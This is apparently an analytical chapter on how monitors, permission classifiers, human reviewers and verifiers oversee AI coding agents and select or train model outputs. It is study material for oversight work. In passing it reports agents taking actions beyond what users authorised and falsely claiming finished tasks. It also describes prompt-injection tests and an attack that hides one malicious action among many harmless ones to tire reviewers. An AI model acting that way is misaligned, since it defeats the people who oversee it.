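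The monitor reduces the loss because a flag and a pass lead to different decisions. A flag raises the probability that an action is bad to 64%, a pass lowers it to 2.3%, and the 9.1% threshold for blocking lies between them. If a miss were more than about 43 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall below 2.3%, and blocking every action, flagged or not, would minimize the expected loss. The monitor would be as accurate as before, but a pass would no longer be strong enough evidence to allow an action.

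In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), four language models reviewed software patches, half of which had failed their tests, and chose whether to accept or reject each one. A separate model served as the monitor. Its sensitivity was 0.545 and its specificity 0.650, so a warning raised the probability of failure from 50% to 61% and an all-clear lowered it to 41%. If rejecting a good patch counts as a loss of 1 and accepting a bad one as a loss of 10, rejecting is better whenever the probability of failure is above 9.1%. Both figures were far above that threshold, so the monitor's verdict should not have changed the decision. Following it would have produced an average loss of 4.9 for each pair of one good and one bad patch, compared with 1 for rejecting both. Combining the monitor's full score with the reviewers' own estimates didn't help, and every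 calibrated pipeline rejected every patch.

When accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were weighted equally, the same combination accepted 58 to 68% of patches and reduced the loss from 1 to between 0.69 and 0.85. The base rate also matters. If only 10% of patches failed, an all-clear from the monitor would lower the probability of failure to 7.2%. That is below the 9.1% threshold, so the monitor would change some decisions even if accepting a bad patch were weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one.

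The study also gives a reason to keep the costs out of the model's prompt. A higher cost should change the threshold but not the estimated probability of failure. But changing the costs and threshold in the prompt moved the reviewers' probabilities by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four models, this was clearly more than the variation between identical runs. When the reviewers made the high-cost decisions themselves, their losses ranged from 1.4 to 3.7, worse than rejecting everything. The losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 when Kudum and colleagues used ordinary code to apply the 9.1% threshold to probabilities that the models had given under equal costs.

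### Two-stage checking in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked the user to approve most commands. In its auto mode, a language model classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the agent can read files and edit those within the project without a check, while other actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in a web page can persuade it to approve an action.

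The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same input and reasons before deciding. This saves compute by limiting the reasoning to a small share of actions, but the second stage can't catch dangerous actions that the first one passed.

The first stage had a false positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. For the full pipeline, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier checks a million actions and one in every 1,000 is dangerous:

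| Policy | Dangerous actions let through | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 0 | – | Under 5 false alarms |
| Full pipeline | 170 | 3,996 | 17% | 5 to 780 false alarms |
| First stage alone | 66 | 84,915 | 1.1% | 780 to 13,850 false alarms |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | 0.1% | Over 13,850 false alarms |

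The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. The first stage alone lets through 104 fewer dangerous actions than the full pipeline but raises 80,919 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if missing one dangerous action is worse than raising about 780 false alarms (80,919/104).

The table also shows Bayes' rule applied at each stage. An action has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous before the first stage, and a 1.1% chance once that stage flags it. The second stage clears 95% of the false alarms but only 11% of the correct flags, so an action that is still flagged has a 17% chance of being dangerous.

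OpenAI's published figures help in judging the assumed base rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, the reviewer checked 720 and denied 7. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If it catches the same share of real dangerous actions, and the actions it never reviews are harmless, at most about 8 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, only 2% of auto mode's blocks would be right, and the first stage alone would be better only if a miss were worse than about 7,800 false alarms.

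The miss rates are much less certain than the false positive rates. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but measured misses on only 52 real dangerous actions. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of the 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, or 90 to 300 misses in the example. The comparison between the stages depends on even fewer cases, because the second stage wrongly cleared only about five actions that the first had flagged. Given the sampling error in that number alone, the 780 figure could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,900.

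According to Anthropic, a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. With the first stage alone, false alarms would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 for the full pipeline. At the first stage's rate, false alarms would therefore interrupt the user more often, as well as cause retries.

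### What the tests of auto mode measured

Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, largely because the tests used very different cases. Anthropic reported a second round of results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 81% figure comes from a stress test that outside researchers ran in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused the same tasks with a newer version of Claude Code.

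| Who ran the test | Cases | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, with testers hired through a research vendor | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety company, working with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
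| Ji and colleagues | Actions taken in response to 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 unauthorised actions on the same requests | 54% |

The 52 real actions are closest to ordinary use, but they are not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

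Ji and colleagues built their test around this kind of ambiguity, using requests that made the goal clear but left open which jobs, services, files or branches the agent could touch. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Youden's J was about −0.02, which is no better than chance. The researchers attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload and do not present it as a contradiction.

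Many of those misses were probably due to missing information. Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on the tasks and recorded 143 unauthorised actions. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything else the agent had read, such as a rule that it could delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and had the checkers rejudge the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 2 of 24 unauthorised actions, down from 16, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be.

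The checker also made different decisions on repeated runs. On the same 24 actions with the original requests, it missed 13 in one run, 10 in another and 16 in a third.

An overseer can lower its miss rate by blocking more, without judging any better. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

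The Apollo results leave a similar question open. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The gain therefore wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied, but Anthropic didn't report a new false positive rate, so part of the gain could come from a stricter threshold.

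In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models with instructions planted in content the models read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% even with auto mode's checks switched off, so the checks had almost nothing to catch.

The cost rule can be inadequate when a user has set explicit rules. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with explicit rules, it blocked all 46 high-risk actions that it rated as poorly authorised, but approved 16 of 30 medium-risk ones, usually because the possible damage was small or reversible. Weighing probability against harm can lead to this result. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors, because a user who sets an explicit limit expects the agent to respect it even when crossing it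 would do little damage.

### Human reviewers as noisy overseers

People who review actions in place of an automated check also miss dangerous ones. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, participants worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and the vendor replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%.

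The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The study also measured only misses, so it does not show how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked harmless commands. But behaviour in real use is consistent with the study's findings. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users evidently scrutinise plans much more closely than routine permission prompts.

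Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This suggests that the testers' attention declined. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for harmless reasons, a smaller share of the flagged ones would contain serious harm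 even if such harm were equally common in both modes.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

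Better code could account for some of the increase in approvals. If the agents made fewer mistakes, the base rate of bad code fell, and by Bayes' rule reviewers would be justified in approving more often on the same visible evidence. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule this out. They consider habituation more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

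Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative. Careful code review can't always make up for careless approval, because some harmful actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code.

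### Limited review capacity

Reviewers' time limits how many flags a monitor can raise in practice. In the auto mode example, the full pipeline blocks 4,826 actions per million, and the first stage alone would block 85,849. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the pipeline's blocks would take a person about 40 hours, and reviewing the first stage's would take about 715 hours.

When a team reviews logs after the fact, it can rank cases by expected harm (the probability that a case is bad times the harm it would do if it is) and start at the top. The number of cases the team has time for then sets the threshold for review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that claimed to have completed a task when they had not. Reviewers who checked the 10% of runs that a simple text classifier scored highest would find 72% of the false claims, and half of the runs they checked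 would be false alarms. If they used the best language model judge's ranking instead, they would find only 13% of the false claims, little better than the 10% expected from choosing runs at random.

Live approvals are harder to manage, because prompts arrive in whatever order the agent produces them, and a dangerous one may come when the reviewer is already tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 labelled agent actions and a simple formula for reviewer fatigue:

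reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A language model scored each action's risk, and Turan varied the score threshold for sending an action to the reviewer. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then drops by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
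|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As more actions go to the reviewer, the share of dangerous actions that get through falls and then rises, forming a U-shape. If few actions go to the reviewer, the monitor lets too many dangerous ones through by itself. If nearly all do, harmless actions exhaust the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. This result comes from a model in which Turan assumed the fatigue formula rather than fitting it to human data, and Turan states that the U-shape follows from that assumption. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, which is optimistic given that Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on.

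The tester study's figures show how the effect could arise even with such weak reviewers. Suppose ten of 500 prompts are dangerous, and a monitor ranks eight of them among the 50 riskiest. If a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous prompts in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, reviewing only the riskiest 50 would catch 1.4 of the ten on average. Reviewing all 500 in random order would catch 0.6. Reviewing the riskiest 50 first and then the rest would catch about 1.5, so the extra reviews do harm only when they come before the riskiest prompts.

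An attacker could exploit fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a strict policy sent 88% of harmless actions for review, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% prevented the attack from succeeding until there were about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that, the attack's success rate eventually rose to 80%, the same maximum as under the strict policy.

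Returning blocked actions to the agent instead of to a person can preserve the person's attention. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times per 10,000 actions. With the automatic reviewer, the agent found another route after four of the seven denials, and only three required a person. The person has more time for each decision but still never sees the dangerous actions that the automatic reviewer approved.

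## Choosing the best of several outputs

A model can write many candidate answers, and an overseer can choose one. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model scores n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In resampling, the model writes new answers until a verifier accepts one.

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but someone still has to pick it out. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough samples, produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems in the MATH problem set. Submitting its most common answer solved only about 43%.

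### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a reward model's score has classical error, and true quality and noise both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. As in the severity example, a candidate's expected true quality is then half its score (measured from the average). On average, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. A developer who could see true quality would pick a candidate with an average true quality of 2.5.

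In general, let σ be the standard deviation of true quality, λ the reliability ratio and m the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 2.51 for 100 draws. The scores have a standard deviation of σ/√λ, so the winner scores mσ/√λ on average. Multiplying by λ gives its true value:

true value of the winner = √λ × σ × m

With perfect perception, the gain from selection would be σ × m. Noise therefore multiplies the gain by the square root of the reliability ratio, 0.71 in this example.

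| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the winner's true value by more, but that true value keeps rising. This kind of noise therefore makes selection less efficient, not harmful. To get a candidate truly worth 2.5, the developer would need about 3,000 candidates instead of the 100 needed without noise.

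*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The average gap between the highest estimate and that option's true value shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. This was still true after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulations in 2007.

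As a remedy, *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (Muehlhauser, 2011) recommends combining each estimate with a prior distribution of true values and choosing the candidate with the highest resulting average. In the reward model example, this means halving every score. If all the scores are equally noisy, the same candidate still wins, and only the developer's expectations change. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change too. For example, a candidate that scores 3 with a reliability of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.5, while one that scores 2 with a reliability of 0.9 has an expected value of 1.8.

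A score calibrated in this way has Berkson error, so it does not overstate the winner's quality on average. If candidates with a calibrated score of 1.8 are worth 1.8 on average, so are the winners with that score, because winning depends only on the scores and gives no further information about quality. This holds only if the candidates come from the population the developer used for calibration.

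That condition fails easily, because developers tend to calibrate on answers to many prompts and then choose among answers to one. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts but only 0.5 among answers to the same prompt. The right multiplier within a prompt is then 0.2, not 0.5. The best of 100 answers to a prompt scores 2.8 on average across prompts. Multiplying by 0.5 gives an estimated quality of 1.4, but the actual average is 0.56. Iyengar found signs of this problem in a verifier's scores for software patches. A correct patch outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when they came from the same task, because the verifier gave higher scores on easier tasks.

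### The ceiling on resampling

A yes-or-no verifier sets a firmer limit on accuracy. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 180 right ones and 80 wrong ones. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer is the same as picking one of those 260 at random, so the result is right 69% of the time. Drawing more answers can't improve on this, since each new answer has the same chance of being wrongly accepted.

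An acceptance works like a monitor's flag. It multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the verifier's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, and the verifier multiplies them by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or about 69%. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1 and therefore a ratio of 76. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.2%. Perfect sensitivity with the current false positive rate of 10% would raise the ceiling only to 71%.

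Youden's J is a poor guide in this case. If the verifier's sensitivity and false positive rate both halved, J would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but the ceiling would stay at 69% and the developer would only need twice as many samples.

With a limit of n samples, the verifier may reject them all. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a right answer is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − acceptance rate)ⁿ. In the example, the acceptance rate is 26%, so this chance is 54% with five samples, 66% with ten and 69% with twenty. With twenty samples, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right.

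A second verifier can raise the maximum accuracy of accepted answers if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two equally accurate and independent verifiers must both accept an answer, 95% of accepted answers will be right. If their verdicts correlate at 0.5, both on right answers and on wrong ones, the figure drops to about 80%.

Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, taking the majority of nine calls to language model judges chosen at random from a pool of eight raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls changed final accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On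 GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The tasks' original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites supplied the gold labels. Each model generated at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Solutions that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger suites if they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

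They also calculated the best limit on attempts when wrong code does damage. A right solution earned 1 point, a wrong solution that passed the tests incurred a fixed penalty, and finding no passing solution scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

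More attempts can hurt because the tasks still unsolved after the first few are mostly hard. In the study's figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every right solution and 25% of wrong ones, so a solution accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. But if the tests reject the first attempt, the task is probably hard, and a solution accepted on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts.

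A developer should not calculate the ceiling from pooled error rates, because this can overstate it. With the same figures, pooling all first attempts gives a ceiling of 84%. The true ceiling is 72%, the average of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, weighted by how common each kind of task is.

Iyengar reports that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, though it seems to be the opposite, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass and they measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. If 10% of the weak model's solutions and 87% of the strong model's are right, then 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are right, compared with 96% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, as Zhou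 and colleagues also found, but it makes far fewer of them.

A developer can partly correct for this in reward models by adjusting the threshold for passing an answer, which a fixed set of tests doesn't have. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each answering model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, and the number of reward models that still favored the stronger model's wrong answers fell to 9.

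### What the ROC curve determines

A verifier that gives scores can work at many thresholds. Its ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at each one, from the strictest at the bottom left to the most lenient at the top right. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the model's initial accuracy fully determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and resampling.

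With two candidates, the only property of the curve that affects accuracy is the area under it (AUROC). If π is the share of answers that are right, best-of-two has an accuracy of π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC. The first term covers pairs in which both answers are right, and the second covers pairs in which only one is right and it scores higher. With very many candidates, the winner's score is nearly always close to the maximum, so only the bottom left of the curve matters. Both methods approach the same ceiling, which is given by the same calculation with the slope of the curve at the bottom left in place of the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate.

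Two verifiers can therefore look identical in small tests and perform very differently in large ones. Compare the pass/fail verifier above with a cautious one that gives top marks to 80% of right answers and to no wrong ones, but can't distinguish the remaining right answers from wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.9. If 20% of answers are right and ties are broken at random, best-of-n gives these accuracies:

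| Candidates | Pass/fail verifier | Cautious verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 44% |
| 10 | 66% | 83% |
| 20 | 69% | 97% |
| No limit | 69% | 100% |

Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy with many candidates cannot, in general, be predicted from accuracy with few. For any accuracies observed up to some number of candidates, there are verifiers that match them almost exactly but whose accuracy then falls to 0% or rises to 100% as candidates are added. In their experiments, several verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-n accuracy on one grade-school maths question up to three candidates, then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set of such questions, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well with few candidates but differed with more.

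A developer can instead label a small pilot sample and use it to estimate the verifier's error rates. Iyengar did this with 32 answers per task and predicted accuracy for up to 8,192 answers. With a simulated verifier, the predictions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. But the fitted curve was more accurate when the developer chose software patches by top score, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3.

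The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt at each software task, filtering patches through a verifier lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

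### When more candidates make the result worse

According to Dorner and colleagues, if answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is not concave. The curve is not concave when answers in some higher range of scores are right less often than answers in a lower range.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve. With few candidates, the group with the higher average usually wins. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, because its extreme scores grow faster. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then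 falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly:

n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively, the formula gives about 3,000 candidates. If they score only 1 point higher, it gives about 7. The formula ignores how common right answers are, so it gives the rough number of candidates at which trouble starts, not the exact best number. In the 2-point case, a right answer outscores a wrong one 87% of the time. This reward model would therefore score well on a test that compares pairs of answers, and the test would not reveal the problem.

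Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Right answers scored higher on average in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n accuracy often rose more slowly than it would have with perfect selection, and in some settings it fell.

They also tested a way to stop sampling early without labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher average represents right answers, and stops once the formula predicts that wrong answers have caught up with right ones. They report the main results for the reward model that most often showed a decline. The method improved accuracy and saved samples on problems where accuracy would have fallen, but it brought no improvement where accuracy was still rising. Its assumption is wrong in the 11% of cases where wrong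 answers score higher on average.

### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of such a decline. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against less accurate proxy reward models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

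They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.9 for 100 candidates. These curves fitted the gold score's gain:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β.

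Independent bell-curve noise can explain the rise in true gain but not the fall. In the table of winners' scores, the expected maximum m is always close to 1.3 × d, so with this noise the true gain is almost linear in d. The term with β must therefore come from other kinds of error, such as wrong answers whose scores vary more than those of right ones.

Larger models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

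Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, and correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should optimise given the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, since that number must affect where the peak lies.

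The resampling ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning that rewards a model when a verifier accepts its answer and penalises KL divergence. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal model produces the same distribution of answers as resampling until acceptance. With the verifier from the earlier example, that model would be right 69% of the time.

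## Training on rewards that are wrong at random

When a developer trains a model on a verifier's verdicts, each mistake changes the model that writes the next answers, whereas a mistake made when only choosing among answers affects just that choice. Over thousands of updates, random errors can average out, while systematic errors can accumulate.

### How verdicts change a model

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

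1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

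Suppose two of the eight answers are right and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why random errors multiply the signal by J

Now suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general:

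gap in expected reward = (1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate = J

Subtracting the group's average leaves the gap between right and wrong answers unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards for that question. If the model is right 25% of the time, this verifier accepts 27.5% of its answers, so σ is 0.45 and the gap is 1.57. With a perfect verifier, the gap would be 2.31.

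Rad and colleagues use this gap to describe how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training. With a learning rate η, and with all right answers and all wrong answers treated as two single options, their equation is:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) arises because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other comes from the way a model turns internal scores into probabilities, which makes a probability close to 0 or 1 hard to change.

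Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether training improves the model. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse until it is always wrong.

### What "rate, not fate" assumes

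Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but does not change where it ends. This holds only if J stays positive for every question as the model changes and training can continue for as long as necessary. The model must also answer correctly some of the time, because otherwise there is no right answer to reinforce.

The verifier's errors must also be independent each time it scores an answer. The verifier in the previous section had a false positive rate of 10%, and the model trained on it was right only 69% of the time. That verifier always gave the same answer the same verdict, so some wrong answers earned full reward every time, and training did not discourage them. If the errors are independent, every wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and every right one 0.9, so the model eventually learns to give right answers.

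A penalty for moving away from the original model also breaks the rule. Training stops where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to where it started. In the standard theory for rewards without group normalisation, training with a penalty of strength β can multiply the odds of a right answer by up to e^(J/β). If the model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.25, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 93%, while a verifier with a J of 0.5 raises it to 65%, however long training lasts.

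Even without a penalty, verifier errors can slow training considerably. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as much training, and their equation implies a larger slowdown when the verifier rejects right answers. With both error rates at 25%, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Reaching 99% takes about 5 times as many, and reaching 99.9% about 14 times. The slowdown grows with accuracy because rewards are divided by their standard deviation. When a model is nearly always right, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation gives the rare mistake more influence on training. False rejections keep the standard deviation large, which reduces that influence.

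*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing closes the accuracy gap in practice. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths with random errors in the rewards, and increased the number of answers per question. The gap persisted even with much more computing. This is evidence against relying on larger groups of answers to compensate for a noisy verifier. It is weaker evidence against the theory, in which larger groups make each update less erratic but don't increase its average size.

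### Random flips in coding tasks

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem, and flipped the verdict on each answer independently. They tested it on 594 other problems and averaged five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% at the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
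|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
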